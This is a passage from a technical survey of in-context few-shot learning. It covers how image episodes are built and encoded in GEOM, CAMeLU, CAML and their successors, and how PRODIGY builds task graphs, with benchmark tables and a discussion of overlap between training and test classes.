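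Vinyals and colleagues attributed the failure to training on episodes of unrelated classes and testing on episodes of similar ones. They suggested drawing training episodes from groups of similar classes but left this for future work. The network may instead have failed because it saw no dogs in training and so never learned the features that distinguish breeds. Their experiment cannot rule this out. In that case, training on episodes of similar birds or similar cars might not have helped much.

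Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*. Their method, GEOM, trains a transformer on Meta-Album, which has 30 small image data sets, three from each of ten domains: large animals, small animals, plants, plant diseases, microscopy, remote sensing, vehicles, manufacturing, human actions and character recognition. In the standard size, every class has 40 images. For each test, they leave out one domain, train on the 27 data sets from the other nine, and give the model 5-way 5-shot problems from the missing domain.

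In the standard version of GEOM, all five classes of an episode come from one data set, so the model often has to separate similar classes, such as five plant diseases. In a merged version, the classes can come from any of the 27 data sets. The standard version did better on 19 of the 30 test sets, worse on ten and the same on one. On average it was only 0.7 points better, and several of the differences are within the variation between runs.

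The merged version scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher in nine of ten comparisons on test episodes that mixed domains. Each version tended to do better on its own kind of episode, as expected from the matching rule, but the effect is small. More than half of the classes in the collection are written characters, so many merged episodes probably contained several similar classes, which would narrow the gap.

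### More classes or more images

Braccaioli and colleagues also found that going from 9 to 18 to 27 training data sets raised accuracy on one large-animal set from 52.4% to 62.7% to 73.3%. Accuracy was higher with all 27 than with 9 on 29 of the 30 test sets, although the gains on microscopy and character recognition were small.

New data sets bring both new classes and more images. To separate these effects, Braccaioli and colleagues trained on three sizes of the collection, without the character domain, and tested on six outside data sets. The table also includes a model trained on episodes from ImageNet. All tests are 5-way, so chance accuracy is 20%.

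| Training data | Classes | Images | CUB (birds) | Meta-iNat (wildlife) | CIFAR-fs (objects) | EuroSat (satellite images) | Aircraft | ISIC (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Album Micro | about 540 | about 21,500 | 62.2% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 25.7% |
| Meta-Album Mini | 1,965 | 78,600 | 88.9% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 39.7% | 31.4% |
| Meta-Album Extended | 1,992 | 1,384,616 | 90.4% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
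| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 79.6% | 76.1% | 85.3% | 56.7% | 38.2% | 27.9% |

From Micro to Mini, the number of images per class stays at 40 while the number of classes rises almost fourfold, and accuracy on CUB rises by 27 points. From Mini to Extended, the number of classes barely changes and the number of images increases about eighteenfold, but accuracy rises only 1.5 points on CUB and falls almost three points on CIFAR-fs. The total number of images also grew in the first step, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding classes. Still, the pattern strongly suggests that new classes help much more than new images of existing classes. The extra images did reduce overfitting, since the model began to overfit after about 200 rounds of training on Mini but kept improving on Extended.

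The exception is manufacturing, where accuracy on one left-out set rose from 73.1% with Mini to 92.1% with Extended. Braccaioli and colleagues suggest that such data sets depend on simple visual features, like texture, which a model learns better from many images per class.

Scores on aircraft and skin lesions are low in every row. The best is 40.9% for aircraft, even though the training domains include vehicles, and 31.7% for skin lesions. Unlike in the tests that leave out a domain, the subjects in these six tests may be familiar from training. For example, the model that scored 90.4% on bird species had trained on many animals.

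### What the encoder has already seen

In GEOM, a frozen ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a vector for the transformer. Leaving a domain out of the transformer's training data does not remove what the encoder learned about that domain from ImageNet.

Braccaioli and colleagues compared class names, first by exact match and then by similarity of meaning, and found that more than half of the classes in the large-animal data sets also occur in ImageNet. On these three sets, the transformer trained on ImageNet episodes scored 90.3%, 98.5% and 95.9%, while GEOM, trained without large animals, scored 73.3%, 63.0% and 76.2%. On plant diseases, where the overlap is small, GEOM led on all three sets by 8 to 11 points. Overall, the ImageNet model was ahead on 17 of the 30 sets. Training on many small data sets can therefore work about as well as training on a large one,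 but which does better depends on the test domain, and overlap inflates the large data set's advantage on some test sets.

Another experiment suggests how much the encoder contributes. Braccaioli and colleagues trained the model on the 30 data sets one after another and tested it on new classes from them. Accuracy on the first large-animal set was 95.3% with the pretrained encoder and 39.6% when the encoder was trained from scratch alongside the transformer. They note that training from scratch would need a different design or more time, so the gap is larger than it would be after proper tuning.

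In the same experiment, the order of the data sets mattered when they were not all available at once. Starting with the hardest gave better results than starting with the easiest on 28 of the 30. In a run that trained on one domain at a time, the model also forgot little. Its accuracy on earlier domains was on average 3.8 points higher at the end than just after it had trained on them.

### Episodes without labels

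So far, every episode has needed class labels. Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*, make episodes from unlabelled images instead. Their method, CAMeLU, trains the same kind of transformer on the same kind of frozen encoder. It builds a 5-way 5-shot episode like this:

1. Draw five images at random and treat each one as a class of its own, with a label from 1 to 5.
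2. Make five altered copies of each image by applying randomly chosen changes, such as cropping, rotation or blurring. The 25 copies form the support set.
3. For each query, alter one of the five images again to get $\tilde{x}$, then blend it with another random image $z$ from the data set:

$$x_q = \lambda z + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{x}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 0.5$$

4. Give the query the label of the image behind $\tilde{x}$, which always makes up more than half of the blend.

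Blending makes the queries less like the support examples. Altered copies of one picture are too easy to match, whereas a query at test time is a different photograph of the same kind of object. Compared with altered copies alone, blending raised 5-shot accuracy on CUB from 75.5% to 80.4%, but on miniImageNet and CIFAR-fs the difference was less than a percentage point either way.

The method gives wrong labels whenever two of the five images happen to belong to the same real class. For C equally common classes, the chance of this is about

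$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{4}\left(1 - \frac{i}{C}\right)$$

If five images are drawn at random and each is labeled as a separate class, the chance that at least two of them share a true class is 1% with the 964 ImageNet classes that Vettoruzzo and colleagues used, about 15% with the 64 training classes of miniImageNet, and about 40% with 20 classes. A CAMeLU model trained on miniImageNet still reached 74.8% accuracy on CUB, so a moderate share of wrong labels seems tolerable.

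Vettoruzzo and colleagues compared CAMeLU with CAML, a similar transformer that trains on labelled episodes. In 5-shot tests, CAMeLU and CAML scored about the same on miniImageNet (92.1% and 92.3%), but CAMeLU did better on CUB (80.4% against 66.8%) and Aircraft (39.1% against 32.1%). CAML did better on 1-shot miniImageNet problems (81.8% against 76.5%). The researchers ran CAML with a smaller model and a weaker encoder than its designers had used, so these figures are weak evidence of how well CAML performs at its best.

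Braccaioli and colleagues later made episodes from Meta-Album in the same way, ignoring its labels. In the tests that leave out a domain, this version beat their own labelled GEOM on every animal, plant, manufacturing, human-action and character set. On one plant set, for example, it scored 90.1% against 78.4%. They focus their comparison on CAMeLU and do not explain this result. One possible reason is that treating every image as its own class produces far more distinct episodes, even if some labels are wrong.

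CAMeLU still depends on labels, because its encoder was trained on labelled ImageNet classes. With encoders trained without labels, its 5-shot accuracy on CUB fell from about 80% to 50% or 60%, depending on the encoder. With CLIP, a stronger encoder trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and two extra training data sets, CAMeLU's accuracy on Aircraft rose to 59.0%. Poor features therefore explain at least part of the low Aircraft scores, although Vettoruzzo and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot check CLIP's training data for overlap with the tests.

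Training CAMeLU with one query per episode instead of 25 gave similar 1-shot accuracy on four of five data sets, but on CUB accuracy fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. CAMeLU also requires the same number of classes in training and testing, so a trainer cannot raise the number in training alone, as Snell and colleagues advise.

### Defaults

These settings are reasonable starting points. Validation classes that resemble the intended use should decide between alternatives.

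| Choice | Default | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classes per episode | 10 to 20 for a 5-way test, with the learning rate tuned to match | Use the test number if the model has a fixed set of labels |
| Examples per class | The number expected at test time | Draw it at random for each episode if the test number will vary |
| Classes in one episode | All from one data set | Mix data sets if test episodes will mix them |
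| Extra data | New classes before more images of old ones | Add images if the task depends on simple features or the model overfits |
| Unlabelled images | Altered copies as support, blended copies as queries | Avoid it for data sets with very few classes, where wrong labels are common |
| Frozen encoder | The strongest available, after checking its training classes against the test classes | Choose one with known training data if the test must measure transfer to new classes |

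## Encoding an episode of images for a transformer

A transformer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and returns a list of the same length. To apply it to an episode of images, a designer must decide what goes into each token, which tokens can exchange information, and which part of the output gives the prediction. Several recent image models, including CAMeLU and GEOM, take most of these choices from CAML, which Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*.

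### From photographs to tokens

Suppose the bicycle mechanic wants CAML to classify one query, given two labelled photographs of each of her three kinds of valve. The calculation has five steps:

1. A frozen encoder turns each of the seven photographs into a vector of 768 numbers. CAML's standard encoder is CLIP.
2. Each support vector gets 256 more numbers, which stand for its label. Both photographs of the first kind of valve get the same 256 numbers.
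3. The query vector also gets 256 more numbers, which stand for "unknown". They are the same for every query, and the model learns them during training.
4. The seven tokens, now 1,024 numbers long, pass through a large transformer.
5. A small network takes the output at the query's position and gives each label a score. It ignores the other six outputs.

For the next query, the model repeats the calculation with the same six support tokens and a new seventh one.

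Meta-training adjusts 302 million weights but keeps the encoder frozen, because further training can damage it. When Fifty and colleagues updated CLIP on their training episodes using Prototypical Networks, 1-shot accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.1% on miniImageNet but fell from 62.4% to 37.9% on Aircraft.

### What attention adds to averaging

The tokens exchange information through attention. In simplified form, each layer changes token $z_i$ to

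$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, V z_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{(A z_i)\cdot(B z_j)}}{\sum_{l} e^{(A z_i)\cdot(B z_l)}}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, and they are largest for the tokens that match $z_i$ in whatever respect $A$ and $B$ pick out. A small network then transforms each token separately.

The vote in Matching Networks is almost a special case of attention. If $A$ and $B$ used only the image part of each token and $V$ copied only the label part, one layer would add a weighted average of the support labels to the query. But a transformer also updates the support tokens, so from the second layer on, every token contains information about the rest of the episode.

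Comparing support tokens with each other can help a transformer classify a query, as an invented example shows. Suppose the encoder gives each photograph two numbers, one for the shape of the valve and one for the brightness of the background. The two examples of class A are (1, 4) and (1, −4), and those of class B are (−1, 4) and (−1, 0). The prototypes are then (1, 0) and (−1, 2). A query at (1, 3) has the same shape value as class A, but its squared distance is 9 from A's prototype and 5 from B's, so a prototype classifier picks B. The support set contains enough information to avoid this mistake, because brightness varies widely within each class while shape does not vary at all. By comparing the support tokens, a transformer can learn to give brightness less weight in this episode. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes, would also classify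 this query correctly, but it must be fitted to every support set.

In CAML, the query can affect the support tokens too. Fifty and colleagues illustrate this with five labelled pictures that a person could sort either by the object shown or by the artistic medium. It makes sense to match by object when the query is a picture of a tower, and by medium when it is a piece of embroidery. CLIP's embedding of the embroidery lies closest to that of an oil painting, so three methods that work directly on the frozen embeddings give the wrong answer, while CAML matches it with the embroidered support example. This is one hand-picked case, so it shows only that the model can do this, not how often it does.

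Liu and colleagues provide broader evidence from RepICL, which uses a similar transformer. They sorted their benchmark's queries by whether the nearest prototype belonged to the right class, which it did for about 64% of them. RepICL correctly classified 27.6% of the other queries, which a prototype classifier always gets wrong, but misclassified 7.7% of those the prototype classifier gets right. Its overall accuracy was about 69%, against 64% for the prototype classifier. Some of the gain comes from RepICL's whitening step, which rescales the embeddings before they reach the transformer.

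### Keeping the order from mattering

The order in which the mechanic lists her six labelled photographs should not change the prediction. Whether the order matters depends on the kind of attention the transformer uses.

Language models such as GPT-3 use *causal* attention, in which the sum over $j$ covers only token $i$ and the tokens before it. If the support set is a bear, a tower and a tree, in that order, the model processes the bear without any information about the other two, and putting the tree first would make it process the tree that way instead. Causal attention suits text, where the model must predict each word from the words before it, but support examples have no natural order.

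CAML uses *non-causal* attention, which sums over every token, and adds no positional information. Reordering the support examples only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output for the query stays the same. *GEOM* and *CAMeLU* also use non-causal attention without positional information. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) puts the query first in the sequence instead of last, which doesn't change the output either.

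A causal transformer can learn to ignore order, but only from data. Woerner and colleagues retrained CAML and Kirsch and colleagues' causal transformer on the same images with the same encoder. On 1-shot miniImageNet, the causal transformer scored slightly higher than CAML, at 97.6% against 97.1%. On data less like the training set it scored lower, at 74.3% against 84.3% on Aircraft and 30.6% against 61.7% on a set of blood cell images. The causal transformer also uses position information and pairs each image with the previous image's label, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of causal attention.

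Causal training can fail in another way if the labels do not change between episodes. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on sequences that alternate between image tokens and label tokens. When the image encoder was pretrained, in-weights learning became easier and in-context learning did not emerge. Reshuffling the labels between episodes removes the in-weights shortcut, which may be why a frozen pretrained encoder helps CAML.

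### Label vectors at equal angles

Which class gets label 1 should not matter. Swapping labels 1 and 2 throughout the support set should swap them in the model's prediction and change nothing else. This depends partly on the 256-dimensional vector that represents each label. If the vectors for labels 1 and 2 are more alike than those for labels 1 and 3, the model will distinguish some pairs of classes more easily than others, whatever the images show.

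Fifty and colleagues use vectors of equal length with equal angles between them, and they make those angles as large as possible. They call this an Equal Length and Maximally Equiangular Set, or ELMES. For $d$ vectors of length 1, the cosine of the angle between any two is

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{d-1}$$

The cosine cannot be lower than $-1/(d-1)$ for all pairs at once, because the sum of the $d$ vectors has squared length $d + d(d-1)\cos\theta$, which cannot be negative.

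With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the vectors lie 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoke wheel:

$$\phi_1 = (1,\; 0), \qquad \phi_2 = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad \phi_3 = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$$

Adding 254 zeros to each vector gives it the number of entries CAML needs without changing the angles between the vectors. The more familiar one-hot vectors, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are only 90° apart.

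To compare such sets, Fifty and colleagues imagine a learned "detector" for each label, a vector that points the same way as the label's vector. They take its dot product with every label vector and apply a softmax to get probabilities. For the first ELMES vector, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the probability of the right label is $e/(e + 2e^{-0.5})$, or 69%. The table compares this probability with those for one-hot vectors and for an unevenly spaced set whose vectors point at 0°, 60° and 180°.

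| Label vectors | Detecting label 1 | Detecting label 2 | Detecting label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMES, 120° apart | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| One-hot, 90° apart | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| At 0°, 60° and 180° | 57% | 55% | 74% |

With the lopsided set, a class that drew label 3 would have an advantage. Fifty and colleagues prove that an ELMES gives the highest probability, provided that all labels are equally easy to detect and the best detector for each label points along that label's vector.

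A model can learn nearly the same arrangement during training. When Fifty and colleagues let CAML learn its five label vectors, the average angle between them was 1.77 radians (101°), close to the 1.82 radians (104°) of an ELMES. Accuracy was about the same on ten of eleven benchmarks. On Aircraft the learned vectors did better, with 66.3% against 63.3% in 1-shot tests, which Fifty and colleagues attribute to chance in training. Using an ELMES therefore removes the need to learn the vectors, but it does not seem to improve accuracy. Its advantage over one-hot vectors also shrinks as classes are added, since the ELMES angle for 20 classes is only 93°, close to the 90° between one-hot vectors.

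CAML's predictions can still change with the assignment of labels to classes, even though the angles between label vectors are equal. The first layer adds a number that depends on the image to one that depends on the label, so changing the label changes the sum. Fifty and colleagues ran 1,000 miniImageNet problems with all 120 ways of assigning five labels to five classes. The probability of the correct class had an average standard deviation of only 0.004 across assignments. The effect may be larger on harder images, since miniImageNet is easy for CAML.

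Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, went further and forced every layer of a transformer to treat all labels alike and all input features alike. After they trained it on linear classification problems, its weights were regular enough that they could write its calculation as an explicit rule that updates the examples, their labels and the query together at each layer. The rule can push the classes further apart, which fits the account of attention above, though only for a simple kind of problem.

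### CAML's results and the question of novelty

Fifty and colleagues trained CAML on 5-way episodes from four data sets: ImageNet, Fungi (species of fungus), MSCOCO (everyday scenes) and WikiArt (paintings). They then tested it on 11 benchmarks without training on any of them. They mainly compared it with P>M>F, a 2022 method that trained on each benchmark's training classes before being tested on it.

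The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy, where chance is 20%. The second column shows the accuracy of a prototype classifier on the same frozen CLIP embeddings that CAML uses.

| Benchmark | Prototypes on CLIP | CAML | P>M>F |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 85.3% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| tieredImageNet | 87.3% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-fs | 57.7% | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 72.2% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
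| CUB | 87.0% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Aircraft | 62.4% | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| meta-iNat | 84.5% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| tiered meta-iNat | 73.8% | 81.9% | 74.8% |
| Paintings | 48.3% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Pascal and Paintings mixed | 52.2% | 63.8% | 60.7% |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 22.7% | 21.5% | 27.0% |

Fifty and colleagues count CAML as matching or beating P>M>F on eight of the 11 benchmarks. In the 1-shot tests, CAML was ahead on five, level on one and slightly behind on CUB and Paintings. It was clearly behind on CIFAR-fs, Aircraft and ChestX, and its accuracy on ChestX was barely above chance.

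The encoder probably explains much of this unevenness. P>M>F used a different encoder, DINO, so the comparison reflects the encoders as well as the learning methods. Fifty and colleagues suggest that CLIP performs poorly on CIFAR's tiny images and that CLIP's training captions rarely distinguish one aircraft model from another. With a larger encoder, CAML's 1-shot accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-fs and 81.8% on Aircraft. It stayed at 21.6% on ChestX, whose classes neither encoder separates.

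Across the 11 benchmarks, CAML beat the prototypes by an average of 6.9 points with one example per class, but by only 1.9 points with five. The transformer seems to help most when the support set is smallest. The prototypes did better in the 5-shot tests on Aircraft and ChestX.

Some of these benchmarks also test CAML on classes from its training data. Like TAIL, CAML trained on all of ImageNet, the source of the classes in miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. It therefore trained on these benchmarks' test classes, though never on their official training sets. It also trained on MSCOCO, which includes all 20 object types in Pascal VOC.

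An experiment by Fifty and colleagues suggests that this familiarity matters. They replaced CAML's CLIP encoder with a ResNet-34, a much weaker encoder that had learned to recognise the ImageNet classes. CAML then scored 16 points lower on CUB and 18 lower on Aircraft. But it scored only 1.5 points lower on miniImageNet and 0.7 points higher on tieredImageNet, two datasets whose test classes the ResNet-34 had already learned.

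Vettoruzzo and colleagues criticised CAML for ignoring this overlap. They retrained it on ImageNet-964, which leaves out the validation and test classes of miniImageNet, and pretrained the encoder without those classes too. CAML's 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 96.2% to 81.8%. The experiment does not show how much of this drop comes from removing the overlap, because this was the run with a smaller model and a weaker encoder, and accuracy fell even further on CUB (from 91.8% to 54.6%) and Aircraft (from 63.3% to 28.9%). It does show that CAML can learn unseen classes of everyday objects from one example.

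In a stricter test, Woerner and colleagues evaluated their retrained CAML on medical data sets that they had kept out of training. With one example per class, it scored 61.7% on blood cells, against 45.3% for prototypes on the same encoder. Prototypes were slightly better on chest X-rays and eye scans.

### What later models changed

*Label vectors.* CAML's maximum number of classes must be set before training, and some of its training episodes must have that many. CAMeLU and GEOM replace the ELMES with a learned linear layer but keep a fixed number of classes. Woerner and colleagues remove the limit in TAIL. For each episode, TAIL draws a few label vectors at random from a large learned dictionary, so every vector gets some training even if no episode has more than five classes. The output layer scores only the vectors drawn for that episode. After training on episodes with at most five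 classes, TAIL outperformed the other methods on 1-shot problems with up to about 70 classes. Beyond that, prototypes and a linear classifier did better.

TAIL processes all the queries of an episode in one sequence. This is faster, but it may also let each prediction draw on the other queries, and Liu and colleagues group TAIL with the methods that use the whole unlabelled query set. CAML handles one query at a time, so access to the other queries may explain part of TAIL's lead over the retrained CAML, which was 5 points on 1-shot Aircraft and 9 on blood cells.

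*PictSure* (Schiesser, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) uses an attention mask that lets support tokens attend to each other and the query attend to them, but stops the query from changing them. Unlike CAML with the embroidery, the model therefore can't reinterpret its support set in light of the query, but it needs to process the support tokens only once.

Liu and colleagues trained RepICL with and without this mask. The unmasked version was 0.5 to 3.8 points more accurate in all 12 test settings. The unmasked version also used the queries in its whitening step, so attention may not account for all of the difference. Their test episodes always contain ten queries from each class, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a user with a single photograph to classify.

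CAML ends with a network that has a fixed number of outputs. RepICL instead averages the transformer's outputs for each class and picks the class whose average is most similar to the query's output. This change made almost no difference to the masked version, but the unmasked version was about a point better with a fixed output layer. RepICL started from CAML's trained weights, but random weights worked as well.

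PictSure has only four transformer layers. With the encoder frozen, Schiesser and colleagues compared training on ImageNet-21K, which has more than 10,000 classes, with training on a mixture of sixteen data sets that included medical, satellite and farming images. The results were almost identical, except with the weakest encoder. The choice of encoder mattered much more than the training data, and models without a pretrained encoder did not train reliably. Braccaioli and colleagues got large gains from adding data sets, but they were adding to a few small collections, whereas ImageNet-21K may already have enough variety. PictSure held up better than CAML on medical images with the same CLIP encoder, so the transformer and its training still matter.

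### The cost of a long support set

Attention compares every token with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. With $n$ support examples and $Q$ queries, the number of comparisons in each layer is

$$\underbrace{Q\,(n+1)^2}_{\text{one sequence per query}} \qquad \underbrace{n^2 + Q\,(n+1)}_{\text{masked queries}} \qquad \underbrace{(n+Q)^2}_{\text{all tokens together}}$$

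The first formula describes CAML. The second describes PictSure and the masked RepICL if they process the support set once, and the third describes TAIL. The table applies the formulas to 5-shot episodes with ten queries per class.

| Classes | One sequence per query | Masked queries | All tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,800 | 1,925 | 5,625 |
| 20 | 2,040,200 | 30,200 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 251,001,000 | 751,000 | 2,250,000 |

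Any of these is practical for five classes. Once the images are encoded, RepICL takes about 5 milliseconds on one graphics card to classify the 50 queries in such an episode. But Woerner and colleagues found that training CAML took too much time and memory at about 20 classes. They could train TAIL on episodes with up to 50 classes, and this version outperformed prototypes and the linear classifier on episodes with up to 100.

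If many queries share the same support set, the transformer can also process that set once and output a classifier that handles each query with less computation. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) uses this approach to predict how strongly a small region of the brain responds to an image. Each token combines an image embedding with a measured response instead of a class label, and support sets contain up to 500 images. The transformer outputs a set of weights, and the predicted response to a new image is the weighted sum of its embedding's entries. With 100 support images, the model predicts responses for about 20,000 brain regions in under 20 seconds.

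## Encoding an episode of graph data

A graph consists of *nodes* and the *edges* that join them. In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are entities such as people, films and cities, and each edge has a type, called a *relation*, such as "directed by" or "born in". Few-shot learning on graphs mostly involves predicting a paper's field or the relation between two entities.

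The examples in a graph episode belong to one large graph, unlike the photographs in an image episode, and much of the information about an example lies in the nodes and edges around it. For instance, a paper with an uninformative title is probably about protein folding if it cites forty papers on the subject. The prompt therefore has to include some of the surrounding graph as well as the examples.

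*PRODIGY* (Huang, Ren et al., 2023) proposed the first method that does this without changing the model's weights. It turns the whole episode into a small graph of its own and runs a graph neural network on it. In each layer of the network, every node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors, a process called *message passing*. After two layers, a node's vector contains information from nodes two edges away.

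### From neighbourhoods to a task graph

PRODIGY classifies the queries of an m-way k-shot episode in five steps:

1. Around each support example and each query, sample the nodes within one or two edges. This neighbourhood is the example's *data graph*. If the example is a pair of entities, the neighbourhood starts from both.
2. Run a graph neural network inside each data graph and reduce the result to one vector. For a paper, this is the final vector of the paper's own node. For a pair of entities, a learned layer combines their two vectors with the largest value of each entry across the neighbourhood.
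3. Build a *task graph*. It has one *data node* for each of the m × k support examples and n queries, which starts from the vector of step 2, and one *label node* for each class. An edge joins every data node to every label node. For a support example, the edge to its own class carries the mark "true" and the other edges carry the mark "false". For a query, the edges carry neither mark and run one way, from the label nodes to the query.
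4. Run a second graph neural network on the task graph, so that the label nodes collect information from the support examples.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each query's vector and each label node's vector. The most similar label is the prediction.

Here is the task graph for a 3-way 2-shot prompt with three queries. Each cell is one edge.

| Data node | Label node 1 | Label node 2 | Label node 3 |
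|---|---|---|---|
| Support example 1 | true | false | false |
| Support example 2 | true | false | false |
| Support example 3 | false | true | false |
| Support example 4 | false | true | false |
| Support example 5 | false | false | true |
| Support example 6 | false | false | true |
| Query 1 | query | query | query |
| Query 2 | query | query | query |
| Query 3 | query | query | query |

The graph has 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 data nodes and 3 label nodes, for a total of 12. Of its 27 edges, 6 are true, 12 are false and 9 connect to queries. In general, for n queries, there are m(k + 1) + n nodes and m(mk + n) edges. These counts exclude the nodes in the nine data graphs, which would add 180 if each graph had 20.

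This layout settles some of the questions that came up with image transformers. The nodes of a graph have no order, so the order of the support examples cannot matter. Queries receive messages but do not send them, so they cannot affect the support set or each other, as with PictSure's mask. The label nodes can start from random vectors, so a class has no fixed identity from one episode to the next. The support examples exchange information only through the label nodes, which Huang and colleagues describe as an information bottleneck.

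In each layer of the second network, node $i$ updates its vector $h_i$ to

$$h_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathrm{BN}\Big(h_i + W_o \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W_v h_j\Big)\Big)$$

where $W_o$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices, BN rescales the numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. A small network computes them from the two nodes' vectors and the marks on the edge between them.

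The marks affect only the weight of a message, not its content, so a false edge cannot push a label node away from an example. The network can only learn to give that example little weight. In the version for knowledge graphs, false edges carry no messages.

The version for citation graphs has one layer on the task graph. All nodes update at once, so the label nodes receive the support vectors while the queries receive only the label nodes' starting vectors. Each label node ends up close to a weighted average of its support examples, much like a prototype. The version for knowledge graphs has two layers, so information from the support set can also reach the queries.

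### Episodes from neighbourhoods and from labels

Most nodes in a large graph have no class label. Huang and colleagues make episodes from them with a task called *neighbour matching*, in which the model has to tell which neighbourhood a node comes from:

$$c_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{V}), \qquad N_i = \mathrm{Neighbor}(c_i, \mathcal{G}, l), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

$$S_i = \{(x_j, c_i)\}_{j=1}^{k}, \qquad Q_i = \{(x_j, c_i)\}_{j=1}^{\lceil n/m \rceil}, \qquad x_j \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(N_i)$$

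The first line samples $m$ nodes at random from the nodes $\mathcal{V}$ of the training graph $\mathcal{G}$ and finds the set $N_i$ of nodes exactly $l$ edges away from each sampled node $c_i$. Each $c_i$ stands for a class, and the nodes in $N_i$ are its members. The second line samples $k$ members of each class as support examples and $\lceil n/m \rceil$ others as queries. For edge classification, each sampled node is replaced by a random edge that contains it.

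A citation graph with 122 million papers has 122 million such classes, and each lasts only for its episode, so the model has no permanent labels to memorise. Some labels will be wrong because a node can lie close to two of the drawn nodes. CAMeLU's unlabelled image episodes have the same flaw, which should be rare in a graph this large.

Where labels exist, PRODIGY also trains on ordinary episodes, which Huang and colleagues call *multi-task* training:

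$$c_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{Y}), \qquad x_j \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\big(\{x : f(x) = c_i\}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels and $f(x)$ is the true label of $x$. Knowledge graphs need no extra labelling for this, since the relation on each edge is its label.

In both kinds of episode, training corrupts the data graphs by deleting some nodes and blanking the features of others, each with a probability of 0.5 per node. The loss is the cross-entropy on the queries, summed over both kinds of episode. An additional loss trains the network to reconstruct the blanked features.

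All training episodes were 30-way 3-shot. Huang and colleagues trained one model on MAG240M, a citation graph of 122 million papers, using equal numbers of neighbour-matching and multi-task episodes. They trained a second model on Wiki, a knowledge graph of 4.8 million entities and 639 relations, using one neighbour-matching episode for every 50 multi-task ones. A run of 10,000 steps took three to four hours on one graphics card.

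### Results on new graphs

Huang and colleagues tested the first model on a graph of 169,000 arXiv papers from 40 fields. They tested the second on three knowledge graphs: ConceptNet (everyday knowledge), FB15K-237 (encyclopedic facts) and NELL (facts that a program extracted from web pages). In each test, they set aside ten labelled examples per class and drew three at random for each prompt.

The main baseline is contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to produce similar vectors for two corrupted copies of the same neighbourhood. The baseline then assigns a query to the class with the nearest average vector, as Prototypical Networks do. A second baseline trains a linear classifier on top of the same network, using the labelled examples from the test graph.

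| Test (3-shot) | Contrastive | Neighbour matching only | Multi-task only | PRODIGY (both) | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, 3-way | 65.1% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| arXiv, 10-way | 36.8% | 46.1% | 37.2% | 46.7% | 30.2% |
| arXiv, 40-way | 17.0% | 23.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 8.0% |
| ConceptNet, 4-way | 44.0% | 46.9% | 51.8% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| FB15K-237, 5-way | 81.4% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
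| FB15K-237, 20-way | 59.8% | 59.9% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| FB15K-237, 40-way | 49.4% | 46.8% | 58.3% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| NELL, 5-way | 83.4% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| NELL, 20-way | 65.7% | 65.7% | 68.4% | 74.7% | 66.2% |
| NELL, 40-way | 56.7% | 54.9% | 51.2% | 60.0% | 55.1% |

PRODIGY beat contrastive pretraining in every test. Huang and colleagues give the gains as relative improvements, so they report 25.1% against 17.0% on 40-way arXiv as a 48% gain. The figures here are from the published version. In an earlier version, the results for NELL differed slightly, such as 72.7% instead of 74.7% for PRODIGY at 20-way, but the ranking of the two methods was the same.

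The comparison with the linear classifier is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 77.7% over the classifier on arXiv, but much of that comes from the 40-way test, where the classifier scored only 8.0%. Averaging embeddings from the same kind of network gave 17.0%, so the classifier had probably overfitted its few examples. Better-tuned linear classifiers can be hard to beat on graphs. *GP2F* (2026) found that linear classifiers on frozen pretrained features were competitive with the best methods that tune a prompt for each graph.

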